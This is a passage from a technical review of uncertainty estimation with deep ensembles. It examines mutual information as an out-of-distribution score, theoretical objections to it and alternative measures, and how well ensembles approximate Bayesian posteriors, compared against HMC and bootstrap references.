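Unseen inputs can also lie between the known classes. In *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*, Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier on two half-moons of points and added three clusters that belonged to neither. One distance-based detector found only the cluster far from the training data, while low softmax confidence identified points near the boundary between the classes. Kaur, Jha and colleagues did not compute the ensemble score. If an ensemble's members all placed the boundary in about the same position, their predictions near it would be uncertain but similar, so the score would be low.

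An unfamiliar input raises the score only if the functions that fit the training data differ there. D'Angelo and Henning give a thought experiment in which a model has only two hypotheses, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input. The data come from $g$, and once they rule out $h$, no uncertainty about the hypothesis remains, even at inputs unlike anything in the data. The Bayesian inference is correct, but $g$ is the only function left, so the score can't rise.

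Finally, the members must disagree confidently for the score to be high, as the bound on the score showed. Suppose a very large ensemble chooses between two classes, and the difference between each member's two logits for an otter comes from a normal distribution with mean zero. Half the members favour each class whatever the standard deviation, but the score is 0.09 nats if the standard deviation is 1 and 0.40 nats if it is 4, out of a possible 0.69. Networks that extrapolate in opposite directions can therefore still get a low score if their logit differences are small.

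### Dependence on the prior over functions

The RBF kernel behaves well because it encodes a prior over functions in which distant inputs have unrelated values. A neural network also has a prior over functions, but its architecture and the prior over its weights determine it indirectly. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021) and a later, longer paper by D'Angelo and Henning examine whether common networks have a prior that makes the exact posterior useful for detection.

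Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for an ordinary network, so the analysis uses very wide ones. With suitably scaled random weights, a network becomes a Gaussian process as its layers grow infinitely wide, and the activation function determines the kernel. For regression, the posterior can then be computed exactly, so poor detection cannot be due to approximation.

They fitted an infinitely wide two-layer network to the two-cluster data, using ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero and are among the most common in practice. The network solved the regression task, but its uncertainty did not follow the data as the RBF kernel's had. On another dataset, whose inputs form two concentric rings, ReLU networks did not give high uncertainty in the empty centre or the gap between the rings.

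D'Angelo and Henning attribute this to two properties of the ReLU kernel: its prior variance varies across the input space, and its values do not behave like a measure of distance. As an example of the second, doubling the input to a ReLU network without bias terms (the constants usually added at each layer) exactly doubles every output. An observation at $x$ therefore also constrains the function at $2x$ and $10x$, however far these are from the data.

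The architecture can also make uncertainty reflect where the data lie. A cosine activation gives a kernel close to the RBF kernel, and the uncertainty looked like that of the RBF example. D'Angelo and Henning then sampled finite-width networks with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and even at moderate widths the results resembled those for infinite width. In a one-dimensional test, they changed only the prior over the network's weights, either scaling the variance by the layer's width or leaving it unscaled. Both versions fitted the data well, but their uncertainty away from the data differed greatly.

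These regression experiments measure disagreement by the standard deviation of the function, not by the ensemble score. D'Angelo and Henning also ran a two-class version, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo instead of exact inference. ReLU networks disagreed little in some regions without data, in both their raw outputs and their probabilities. When disagreement is small, the score is roughly proportional to the variance of the probabilities, so it should also be low in those regions.

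A prior that is good for detection may be worse for the task. For data with a periodic pattern, D'Angelo and Henning compared the RBF kernel with one that assumes periodicity. The periodic kernel had a lower test error (0.014 against 0.029, with wide margins of error), but its uncertainty no longer showed where the data were. If we know that the pattern repeats, we should be confident about the next repetition even without data there, so good extrapolation conflicts with high uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs.

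These experiments show that a correct posterior can fail to flag novel inputs, but not how often this happens with large image classifiers. The closest test used regression on pairs of handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images per pair. Kernels similar to the RBF had the best accuracy but were not particularly good at detecting OOD images, so their advantage in two dimensions did not carry over. D'Angelo and Henning suspect this is because distance between raw pixels is a poor measure of similarity between images.

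*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) examines what happens to a ReLU network's prediction as one input feature grows without limit. The network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. The input eventually stays in a single region, where each logit changes at a constant rate, so the softmax saturates and the prediction stops changing. The paper claims that, under mild conditions, an ensemble's prediction also stops changing, and its mutual information settles at a fixed value instead of continuing to rise.

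A fixed value can still be high. Suppose that in each member one logit eventually grows faster than the rest, so the probability of the corresponding class approaches 1. If that class differs between members, they still disagree however far the input moves, but if it is the same for all of them, the score falls to zero. The result is therefore less damaging than it may sound, and ordinary images cannot approach the limit because pixel values have a limited range. But it does undermine the idea that more distance must mean more disagreement.

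### Uncertainty about labels and uncertainty about novelty

Li and colleagues object to using a classifier's uncertainty for OOD detection, because it concerns which known label to assign rather than whether the input comes from a different distribution. A classifier may be uncertain about a familiar photo because it contains several objects that fit different labels. It may also be confident about a dog that happens to have the features it uses to tell trucks from cars. The photo is mainly a problem for ensemble entropy, because the mutual information score subtracts uncertainty that the members share. The dog is a problem for both measures if all the members rely on the same features.

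Li and colleagues argue that epistemic uncertainty cannot be the same thing as being OOD. As the training data grow without limit, the posterior collapses onto one parameter setting and epistemic uncertainty vanishes for every input, but OOD inputs still exist. They illustrate this with a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks that has a Bayesian last layer on features from an already trained network. As they added training data, the posterior contracted and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network without a posterior.

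This argument is limited by a point D'Angelo and Henning had made four years earlier, that disagreement may persist outside the range of the training data even when those data are infinite. Suppose every cat in the data has pointed ears and slit pupils, and every dog has floppy ears and round pupils. One network might classify by ears and another by pupils. No number of such photos would favour one rule over the other, but the networks would disagree about an animal with pointed ears and round pupils. Li and colleagues' last layer has relatively few parameters and fixed features, so data can determine its parameters. The parameters of a whole deep network can differ in ways that don't affect its predictions on familiar images.

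Disagreement in a deep ensemble therefore need not collapse, but it can, since training may lead every member to the same rule. Li and colleagues are right that novelty and uncertainty about labels are different quantities, but one may still be a useful sign of the other, as fever is of infection. They also accept that methods of this kind sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. How well the score indicates novelty has to be tested empirically, and the answer may change with the data and the architecture.

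### Why a new appearance can raise the score too

The lack-of-constraint argument makes no reference to classes. In Gaussian process regression this is visible in the formula for the variance, which contains the training inputs but not their labels. With a fixed kernel, a foggy dog and an otter at the same distances from the training images get exactly the same variance. If the members of an ensemble behaved in the same way, and wolves and otters were both unseen classes, we would expect the following scores:

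| | Looks like the training images | Looks different |
|---|---|---|
| Known class | Dog in clear daylight: low | Dog in thick fog: high |
| Unseen class | Wolf in clear daylight: low | Otter under water: high |

The score would then depend on the column, not the row, so a detector based on it would flag the dog in fog and miss the wolf.

Information gain has the same problem. Learning that a grey shape in the fog is a dog could give a model a lot of information about the parameters that handle low-contrast images, even though "dog" is a known label. Mukhoti and colleagues' argument requires this gain to be small, because the class is familiar.

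Real networks' predictions need not follow pixel distance, which may help the score separate unseen classes from changes in appearance. Li and colleagues note that people design architectures and data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of training images, to keep predictions stable when only the appearance changes. If the training set includes dogs with artificial fog, the ensemble members also learn from foggy images and should agree more about a dog in real fog. They might still disagree about an otter, a class they have not seen. But the same stability can hide a new class, because a network that has learned to ignore texture, for example, may ignore what distinguishes an otter from a cat.

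How much the score responds to class rather than appearance therefore depends on what the ensemble members have learned to ignore. We can't tell from a high score alone whether an image shows a new class, and if an experiment changes class and appearance together, we can't tell which one raised the score. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, for example, trained on house numbers and tested on photographs of objects, which belonged to new classes and also looked very different. Separating the two effects requires test images of unseen classes that look like the training images, and images of known classes that don't.

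## Theoretical objections to mutual information as a measure of ignorance

Mutual information may be a poor measure of how little a model knows, even if unseen classes make plausible models disagree. Wimmer and colleagues argue that it measures divergence between hypotheses rather than ignorance. Because they object to the formula itself, their argument would apply as much to an exact posterior as to an ensemble of five networks.

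The argument involves two levels of probability. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the example of a weather forecaster. She may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or she may estimate it at 20% but be very unsure of that estimate because she has little data. A second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over probabilities, represents her uncertainty about the chance. A posterior over a classifier's parameters gives such a distribution for each input, because each parameter setting produces its own predicted probabilities.

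### The required properties

Wimmer and colleagues list six properties that measures of uncertainty should have. Five of them constrain epistemic uncertainty:

| Epistemic uncertainty should | Does mutual information comply? |
|---|---|
| never be negative | Yes |
| be zero if the class probabilities are known for certain | Yes |
| be highest if all class probabilities are equally credible | No |
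| not fall (or, in a strict version, rise) if the second-order distribution spreads out around the same mean | Yes, though Wimmer and colleagues say no |
| stay the same if the second-order distribution shifts without changing shape | No |

The remaining property is that aleatoric uncertainty should not fall when the distribution shifts towards equal class probabilities. Some of the requirements also apply to total uncertainty. Ensemble entropy depends only on the mean prediction, so it cannot rise when the distribution spreads out around that mean. Wimmer and colleagues count this as a failure of the strict version.

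Wimmer and colleagues object that mutual information can fail to rise when a distribution spreads out around the same mean, but it always does rise, as Sale and colleagues, who include four of the critique's five authors, later proved. The critique's counterexample moves from two equally credible probabilities, 0.45 and 0.95, to a uniform distribution from 0 to 1. This changes the mean from 0.7 to 0.5, and mutual information still rises, from 0.168 to 0.193 nats. The proof writes mutual information as the average KL divergence of the predictions from their mean. KL divergence from a fixed mean is a convex function of the prediction, so spreading the predictions out increases its average.

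### Two states of belief

The main counterexample needs only two classes. Let $\theta$ be the probability that an input belongs to class 1, and suppose every value from 0 to 1 is equally credible. The averaged prediction is 50–50, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. The average entropy at a known $\theta$ is

$$\int_0^1 \big[-\theta\ln\theta-(1-\theta)\ln(1-\theta)\big]\,d\theta=\frac14+\frac14=0.5$$

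so the mutual information is 0.693 − 0.5 = 0.193 nats. Now suppose there are only two candidates, certainty of class 1 and certainty of class 2, and they are equally credible. The averaged prediction is still 50–50, but the entropy at a known $\theta$ is zero, so the mutual information is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two classes.

Wimmer and colleagues consider a learner in the uniform state more ignorant than one with two candidates, because the uniform learner has ruled nothing out. The learner with two candidates already knows that the label is not random, and a single label would tell it which class is right.

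The opposite answer is also defensible if ignorance means the uncertainty about the label that learning $\theta$ would remove. With two certainties, anyone who learned $\theta$ could predict the label perfectly, so ignorance accounts for all 0.693 nats of uncertainty. In the uniform state, learning $\theta$ would still leave 0.5 nats on average.

The answers differ because one is about $\theta$ and the other about the next label. Suppose each learner could observe many independent labels for the same input. The learner split between two certainties gains 0.693 nats of information about $\theta$ from the first label and none from later ones. The learner in the uniform state gains an expected 0.193 nats from the first label and 0.137 from the second. After seven labels its expected total is 0.716 nats, which is more than the other learner can ever gain, and the total keeps growing. The uniform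 state therefore leaves more to learn about $\theta$, but mutual information measures only the expected gain from the next label.

The requirement that mutual information fails, that a measure be highest for the uniform state, also conflicts with the requirement about spreading. Replacing each $\theta$ in the uniform state by 1 with probability $\theta$ and by 0 otherwise spreads the distribution out without changing its mean, and produces the state with two certainties. A measure that always rises with spread must therefore rank the two certainties above the uniform state. A measure that never falls with spread could satisfy both requirements, but only by giving the two states the same value. Sale and colleagues themselves describe the requirement about the uniform state as "not without controversy", particularly in statistics and decision theory.

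The objection matters for novelty detection if novel and familiar inputs produce different kinds of disagreement. Suppose a photo of an otter makes the networks scatter their predictions between cat and dog, while an odd photo of a cat makes some networks confident it is a cat and others confident it is a dog. Mutual information then ranks the cat as more novel than the otter.

### Dependence on where the predictions lie

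Mutual information depends on where the candidate probabilities lie as well as how far apart they are. It is 0.020 nats for equally credible values of 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.075 nats for 0.8 and 1. Wimmer and colleagues regard this as a defect, because the learner seems equally well informed in both cases. Their example compares a uniform distribution from 0.3 to 0.7 with one from 0.45 to 0.85. They report 0.04 and 0.08 bits, but integration gives 0.039 and 0.043 bits, so the effect is small in this example.

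The dependence makes sense if the aim is to measure information. A single label of class 2 would rule out $\theta = 1$, while no single label could rule out $\theta = 0.4$ or $\theta = 0.6$.

### The term that the score subtracts

Wimmer and colleagues also object to treating the average entropy at known parameters as aleatoric uncertainty. In the uniform state this average is 0.5 nats, but the true value could be anywhere from 0 to 0.693 nats. The average is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true value, and it depends on what the learner does not yet know.

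Wimmer and colleagues illustrated this by training ensembles of ten networks on different fractions of CIFAR-10, with entropies scaled to a maximum of 1. The average member entropy fell from 0.71 with 1% of the training images to 0.05 with all of them, although the labels were no less noisy. In another test, they trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones, then showed them irregular polygons, a class absent from training. Both the average member entropy and the mutual information of the deep ensemble rose. Because mutual information subtracts the average member entropy, it left out part of the response to novelty. These ensembles only approximate a posterior, but the mathematical point does not depend on the approximation.

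The objection also applies to treating total uncertainty as the sum of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Before a learner has seen any data, total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum. If they have the same maximum, aleatoric uncertainty must be zero, even if the label is a coin flip. Wimmer and colleagues suggest that the difference between total and epistemic uncertainty is at best a lower bound on aleatoric uncertainty.

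### Comparing members with each other

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues argue in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) that KL divergence should compare a model's prediction with the true one, but mutual information uses the average prediction in place of the truth. The average may be a prediction that no plausible model makes. For example, if two equally plausible models are each certain of a different answer, the average is 50–50, which neither model predicts.

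They instead treat each plausible model in turn as the true one. For an ensemble, this gives the expected pairwise KL divergence:

$$\mathcal K=\frac1{M^2}\sum_{m=1}^M\sum_{j=1}^M \mathrm{KL}(p_m\,\|\,p_j)$$

The pairwise measure equals the score plus the reverse mutual information, $\frac1M\sum_j \mathrm{KL}(\bar p\,\|\,p_j)$, which measures divergence from the average prediction to the members' predictions. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) also sets out all three divergences. In pattern C, where three members confidently choose different classes, the score is 0.70 nats and the reverse term is 0.93 nats, which sum to 1.64 nats before rounding.

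The pairwise measure removes the average but does not resolve the objection about ignorance. It is 0.5 nats in the uniform state and infinite for the two certainties, so the gap between them widens. Schweighofer and colleagues nevertheless report that their measure gives more sensible results than mutual information on examples of this kind.

The main cost is sensitivity to probabilities near zero. Suppose two members give 99% to opposite classes. The score is 0.637 nats and the pairwise measure is 2.25. At 99.99%, the score rises only to 0.692, while the pairwise measure doubles to 4.60. A tiny change in the networks' confidence can therefore change the measure greatly. Computation need not be a problem, because the double sum simplifies to

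$$\mathcal K=-\sum_k \bar p_k\left(\frac1M\sum_j \ln p_{j,k}\right)-\frac1M\sum_m H[p_m]$$

which takes time proportional to $M$, not $M^2$. When disagreement is small, $\mathcal K$ is about twice the score, so both rank inputs in nearly the same order. They can differ substantially only when members disagree strongly.

### Choosing another loss

Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, generalise the comparison. A scoring rule assigns a loss to a probabilistic prediction once the label is known. It is proper if predicting the true probabilities gives the lowest expected loss. Let $L(q,p)$ be the expected loss from predicting $q$ when the truth is $p$. The extra loss from not knowing the truth is $D(q,p)=L(q,p)-L(p,p)$, and the measures are

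$$\text{aleatoric}=\mathbb E_p[L(p,p)],\qquad \text{epistemic}=\mathbb E_q\,\mathbb E_p[D(q,p)]$$

where $q$ and $p$ are independent draws from the second-order distribution. The log loss, $-\ln q_y$ for label $y$, gives the expected pairwise KL divergence. If the learner predicts the average instead of a random draw, the same loss gives mutual information. The Brier score, which is a squared error, gives $D(q,p)=\sum_k(q_k-p_k)^2$. The zero–one loss counts only whether the most probable label is correct. It gives $D(q,p)=\max_k p_k-p_{\hat k}$, where $\hat k$ is the most probable label under $q$. There is also a spherical rule, with $D(q,p)=\lVert p\rVert_2-\sum_k q_kp_k/\lVert q\rVert_2$ in its standard form.

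The loss can be chosen to suit a particular decision. If every plausible probability of disease lies between 51% and 99%, a doctor who only has to choose the more likely diagnosis would make the same choice at any of them, so the measure based on zero–one loss is zero. The measure based on log loss is still positive because the probabilities differ. But someone has to choose the loss, and no choice is obvious for an otter, because none of the available labels is correct. The zero–one measure would also miss an otter if all the networks called it a cat with different degrees of confidence.

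### One label at a time

Sale and colleagues treat classification as a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each label, and add up the uncertainty. Their label-wise variance measure of epistemic uncertainty is

$$V=\sum_{k=1}^K\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^M(p_{m,k}-\bar p_k)^2$$

The aleatoric part is the average over $m$ of $\sum_k p_{m,k}(1-p_{m,k})$, and the total is $\sum_k\bar p_k(1-\bar p_k)$. An entropy version adds up the mutual information for each yes-or-no question. The variance version meets the objection about location, since shifting all the predictions by the same amount leaves their variance unchanged, but the entropy version does not meet it. Neither version is highest in the uniform state.

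Both have the advantage of identifying which labels are in doubt. For a scan with several tumours, Sale and colleagues found little epistemic uncertainty about melanoma but a lot about lung cancer and lymphoma. A hospital could then collect more examples of those two diseases. The drawback of variance is that it gives little weight to disagreement about improbable classes. When disagreement is small, mutual information weights the variance of a class with a probability of 1% fifty times as heavily as that of a class with a probability of 50%, while the variance measure weights them equally.

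### Sets without probabilities

A credal set represents a learner's beliefs as a set of plausible predictions, without assigning a probability to each. Hofman and colleagues give two reasons to prefer this to a second-order distribution. First, a uniform distribution can represent both complete ignorance and exact knowledge that all outcomes are equally probable. Second, a uniform distribution over models does not generally produce a uniform distribution over predictions, so a learner with no information about which model is right can appear informed about a particular input.

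Shaker and Hüllermeier describe two measures for a credal set $Q$. One is the difference between the highest and lowest entropies in the set:

$$E(Q)=\max_{q\in Q}H[q]-\min_{q\in Q}H[q]$$

The other is the generalised Hartley measure:

$$GH(Q)=\sum_{A\subseteq\mathcal Y}m_Q(A)\ln|A|,\qquad m_Q(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A}(-1)^{|A\setminus B|}\min_{q\in Q}q(B)$$

Here $\mathcal Y$ is the set of labels, and $m_Q(A)$ is the probability assigned to a group of labels $A$ without dividing it among those labels. In pattern C, every member gives each animal at least 5%. If the set of predictions consists of all mixtures of the members' predictions, the remaining 85% could belong to any of the three animals, so the measure is $0.85\ln 3=0.93$ nats. Hofman and colleagues also propose the largest divergence between any two predictions in the set, which is 2.46 nats in pattern C with the log loss.

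Credal sets come closest to meeting the objection about ignorance, because a set containing every possible prediction gets the highest value of both $E$ and $GH$. However, if the set can include mixtures of predictions, two opposite predictions, each made with certainty, produce the same set and so the same values.

Leaving out probabilities also makes the measures sensitive to a single outlying member. If 49 networks assign probability 1 to "cat" and one assigns probability 1 to "dog", the score is 0.098 nats, but $E$ is 0.693, the same as for an even split. $GH$ is also a sum over all groups of labels, and the number of groups doubles with each added class. Hofman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has found a fully satisfactory way to divide uncertainty for credal sets. The parts calculated by subtraction, including $E$, lack most of the desired properties.

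The table compares the measures on the two states of belief and pattern C. The credal sets include all mixtures. The Brier and zero–one values are losses and are not measured in nats.

| Measure | Every probability equally credible | Two certainties | Pattern C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 0.193 | 0.693 | 0.704 |
| Expected pairwise KL | 0.500 | infinite | 1.638 |
| Pairwise Brier | 0.333 | 1.000 | 0.963 |
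| Pairwise zero–one | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.567 |
| Label-wise variance | 0.167 | 0.500 | 0.482 |
| Label-wise entropy | 0.386 | 1.386 | 1.187 |
| Credal: entropy difference | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.704 |
| Credal: generalised Hartley | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.934 |

None of these measures ranks the uniform state higher, so replacing mutual information with one of them would not produce the ordering that Wimmer and colleagues want. The replacement may still improve detection for other reasons, which could be tested on benchmarks.

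### Information gain as a defence

Mutual information measures the expected information gain from a label, which makes it well suited to choosing what to label. A learner that can request only one label should prefer an input on which two ensemble members are each certain of a different label, since the true label will resolve the disagreement. Wimmer and colleagues accept the mathematics but object to interpreting mutual information as a measure of ignorance.

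Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) qualify the defence in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, arguing that BALD is often best understood as an approximate measure of the short-run reduction in uncertainty about parameters. That makes it useful for choosing data, but not optimal if the aim is better predictions. For example, a label may reveal a lot about parameters that affect only predictions on badly blurred photos, which the user will never submit. The defence also doesn't carry over directly to novelty, for the same reasons that weaken Mukhoti and colleagues' argument from information gain.

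### The dispute over the two kinds of uncertainty

Bickford Smith and colleagues think the larger problem is that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different quantities. "Aleatoric" can refer to noise in the training data, noise in the test data, the average entropy at known parameters, or the entropy that would remain after training on unlimited data. "Epistemic" can refer to uncertainty about the parameters, the information gain from a label, or the fall in predictive entropy that unlimited data would bring. These quantities can coincide in special cases but generally differ.

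Mutual information only estimates that long-run fall in entropy, and it can be far off. In the uniform state it is 0.193 nats. If the true $\theta$ is 0.5, even unlimited labels would leave the prediction at 50–50, so the fall is zero. If the true $\theta$ is 1, the fall is 0.693 nats. The estimate is right on average if the learner's beliefs are right, but it may be wrong for the input in question. Bickford Smith and colleagues also consider it misleading to claim, as Kendall and Gal do, that epistemic uncertainty increases for inputs outside the training data while aleatoric uncertainty does not.

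Their alternative starts from a decision. Given a loss $\ell(a,z)$ for taking action $a$ when the unknown quantity is $z$, uncertainty is the lowest loss the learner can expect under its current beliefs $p$:

$$h[p]=\min_a \mathbb E_{z\sim p}[\ell(a,z)]$$

The lowest achievable expected loss is entropy under log loss and variance under squared error, so people facing different decisions may need different measures of uncertainty. The reducible part of that uncertainty is the amount by which new data would lower the expected loss. On this view, it makes little sense to ask which of two states of knowledge reflects more ignorance until someone specifies the decision and the data that could inform it.

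*JUCAL* (2026) describes aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that would remain even if the true label probabilities were known. Knowing them exactly would remove all epistemic uncertainty. But an input from an unseen class, such as an otter given to a classifier whose only labels are cat, dog and horse, has no true label probabilities. On this definition, neither kind of uncertainty then has a correct value for the score to estimate.

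## How closely a deep ensemble matches the Bayesian posterior

The objections so far apply even to an exact posterior. In practice, the score is computed from a few trained networks, and the derivation assumed without justification that these are draws from the posterior. Whether the score estimates Bayesian mutual information depends on the distribution that training actually draws the networks from.

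### What training samples

Each member starts at random parameters and follows the loss gradient downhill until it reaches a minimum. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi et al., 2023) analyses an idealised version of this process, with infinitely small steps and countably many minima. It proves that the probability of a member ending at a given minimum equals the share of random starts from which the descent leads there. The posterior weight of that minimum depends instead on how well the nearby parameter settings fit the data, how probable they are under the prior, and how large a region they occupy.

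Suppose the loss has two minima, A and B. Shown an otter, the network at A assigns probability 1 to "cat", and the network at B assigns probability 1 to "dog". If 70% of random starts lead to A and the rest to B, a very large ensemble gives a score of 0.611 nats. If the posterior puts only 10% of its weight around A and the rest around B, the Bayesian mutual information is 0.325 nats, so the ensemble's score is too high. With other numbers, the score could be too low.

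The theorem simplifies by treating minima as isolated points. In a real network they form continuous sets, but Wild and colleagues say that the dependence on the starting distribution remains. They conclude that a deep ensemble is not a Bayesian procedure in any commonly accepted sense. D'Angelo and Fortuin had already objected in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) that an ensemble may visit many different solutions without sampling them in the right proportions.

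### The argument for a Bayesian reading

Wilson and Izmailov nevertheless argued in 2020, as D'Angelo and Fortuin report, that deep ensembles are a compelling approach to Bayesian model averaging. The case for this is strongest when we compare ensembles with other computationally practical methods. The posterior of a neural network has many regions of high probability, or modes. Variational inference, a common alternative, fits a simple distribution to the posterior. This is usually a single bell-shaped distribution, which covers at most one mode. An ensemble can reach several modes, though it has only one network in each. If networks from the same mode make similar predictions, five networks from five modes may represent the posterior's disagreement better than a thousand from one mode.

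In a small example in *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020), the reference posterior comes from Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of sampling methods that includes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). The ensemble came closer to this reference than simple variational inference did. However, the ensemble's mean and standard deviation still differed clearly from the reference, and it gave no estimate of the spread around each mode.

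Replacing each member with a Bayesian network that has its own local posterior could restore the missing spread. *On Local Posterior Structure in Deep Ensembles* (2025) compares such ensembles with ordinary ones, which generally did as well or better once the ensembles were large enough. But this result concerns performance on familiar data, which constrain the members' predictions more than an unfamiliar input such as an otter does.

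### Comparisons with posterior sampling

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) made the most thorough comparison for a realistic image classifier in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They ran HMC on a 20-layer network with 40,960 training images from CIFAR-10, using 512 processors. The run took as much computation as more than 60 million epochs of ordinary training, so it is not a practical method. They kept 720 samples and compared them with other methods, including an ensemble of 50 networks.

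The ensemble's predictive distribution differed from HMC's. It was about as close to HMC's as that of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, a sampling method that takes less compute, and closer than that of variational inference. This supports Wilson and Izmailov's comparison. But a predictive distribution is an average over networks, and the same average can come from networks with very different mutual information scores, as we saw, so similar averages are weak evidence that the mutual information is similar.

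HMC is also only an approximate reference. Three separate runs gave closely matching distributions for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 test images, but some of the networks' parameters were still far from converged.

Izmailov and colleagues then used the confidence of the averaged prediction to detect two sets of unseen classes. The AUROC for CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10, was 85.7% with HMC and 85.3% with the ensemble. For house numbers, it was 88.1% with HMC and 85.3% with the ensemble. The more faithful posterior helped with house numbers, but hardly at all with the images that resembled the training data. We don't know from this test how either method would have done with mutual information.

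HMC did worse on familiar classes whose appearance had changed. Izmailov and colleagues tested the networks on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of artificial corruption, and the HMC samples had the lowest accuracy of all the methods. When the corruption was severe, even a single ordinary network was more accurate. On some uncorrupted test images, samples from one HMC run moved back and forth between giving the correct label a probability near 1 and a probability near 0. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that their broad prior over weights favours very confident classifiers, so the samples contradict each other while their average remains reasonable. Such an image would have high mutual information even though it is uncorrupted and its class is familiar, so a score closer to the Bayesian one is not automatically a better sign of novelty.

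*Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) uses the same network architecture to test ensembles whose members also switch off units or connections at random. In several settings, these ensembles gave more accurate posteriors than ordinary deep ensembles, so ordinary deep ensembles are not the best computationally practical approximation.

### The bootstrap as a substitute for the posterior

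*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, by Jain and Bates, compares the score with a reference computed using the bootstrap instead of posterior samples. The bootstrap imitates collecting new training sets by reweighting the existing one.

Their starting point is the earlier expansion for small disagreement, which they derive for a large number $n$ of training examples:

$$I(Y;\theta \mid x,D)\approx\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{k=1}^K\frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k},\qquad \sigma_k^2=g_k^{\top}\,\mathcal I^{-1}g_k$$

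Here $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$ at the true parameters, and $g_k$ is the gradient of that probability with respect to the parameters. The Fisher information matrix $\mathcal I$ measures how much a typical training example narrows down each combination of parameters. The quantity $\sigma_k^2/n$ is approximately the posterior variance of the predicted probability. An input has high mutual information if its prediction depends on combinations of parameters that the training data constrain only loosely.

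With two classes, the expansion becomes $v/(2p(1-p))$, where $v$ is the variance of the predicted probability. If the predicted probability has a standard deviation of 0.02, the mutual information is 0.0008 nats when the true probability is 50% and 0.0042 nats when it is 95%. Jain and Bates find this difference sensible, because more data can remove doubt about a nearly certain outcome. Wimmer and colleagues consider the same dependence on the probability a defect.

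The bootstrap estimate takes four steps:

1. Draw random positive weights for all the training examples.
2. Train a network on the weighted data.
3. Repeat this many times with new weights.
4. Apply the formula for the ensemble score to the resulting networks.

Jain and Bates prove that the ratio of the Bayesian mutual information to this estimate tends to 1 as $n$ grows, because under their assumptions the posterior and the bootstrap fits both approach normal distributions with the same covariance, $\mathcal I^{-1}/n$. In a simulation with a two-parameter logistic regression, where sampling the posterior is easy, the two methods gave almost the same mutual information.

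A deep ensemble does no reweighting, since its members differ only in their random seeds, which fix the initial parameters and the order of the data. To connect the two, Jain and Bates split the bootstrap estimate. Let $p_{b,s}$ be the prediction of a network trained on reweighted dataset $b$ with seed $s$, let $\bar p_b$ be the average over seeds, and let $\bar p$ be the average over everything. Then

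$$I_{\text{boot}}=\underbrace{H[\bar p]-\mathbb E_b\,H[\bar p_b]}_{\text{data resampling}}+\underbrace{\mathbb E_b\,H[\bar p_b]-\mathbb E_{b,s}\,H[p_{b,s}]}_{\text{training randomness}}$$

Suppose we train networks on two reweighted datasets, using two seeds for each. On one dataset the networks give "cat" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and on the other 0.7 and 0.3. The dataset averages are 0.7 and 0.5, and the overall average is 0.6. Data resampling then contributes 0.021 nats and training randomness 0.092, for a total of 0.113. The ensemble score has the same form as the training-randomness term, but uses the original data instead of the reweighted datasets.

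Jain and Bates measured these parts on four tasks. For CIFAR-10, they trained ten networks on the original data and ten on each of ten reweighted versions. For ImageNet, they used 1.28 million images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, and trained four networks on the original data and four on each of four reweighted versions. For ISIC, they trained a small network on features from a pretrained one to tell benign from malignant skin lesions, using 900 images. For AG News, they fine-tuned a small language model to sort news articles into four topics. Each size in the table is a ratio, given by the slope of a line fitted through the origin across the test inputs.

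| Compared with training randomness | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | ISIC | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of data resampling | 0.21 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Size of the ensemble score | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Rank correlation of the ensemble score | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.96 |

Training randomness made up the larger part of the bootstrap estimate on every task, and the ensemble score tracked it closely. Dividing the ensemble's ratio by the sum of the estimate's two parts shows roughly how much of the estimate an ensemble recovers, from 54% for ISIC to 78% for CIFAR-10. The high rank correlations matter more for detection, which depends only on the ranking, but they compare the score with only one part of the estimate.

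These ratios probably overstate the effect of resampling. An average over a few seeds is noisy, so the averages for two datasets differ even if resampling has no effect. If every network gets a new seed and disagreement is small, noise alone gives a ratio of about 0.10 with ten networks on each of ten datasets, and about 0.25 with four networks on each of four datasets. Noise could account for half of the ImageNet ratio.

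### What the bootstrap result leaves open

The theorem applies to the bootstrap estimate and does not cover the ensemble score. It also assumes that the model is well-specified, meaning that some parameter setting gives the true label probabilities, and identifiable, meaning that enough data would single out this setting. Jain and Bates acknowledge that both assumptions are tenuous for deep networks. Identifiability literally fails, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters without changing any prediction.

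That failure is harmless, but a failure to determine which features to classify by is not. In the earlier example, cats have both pointed ears and slit pupils, so no amount of ordinary data would decide between classifying by ears and classifying by pupils. A novelty detector relies on this sort of disagreement, which an identifiable model cannot have in the long run.

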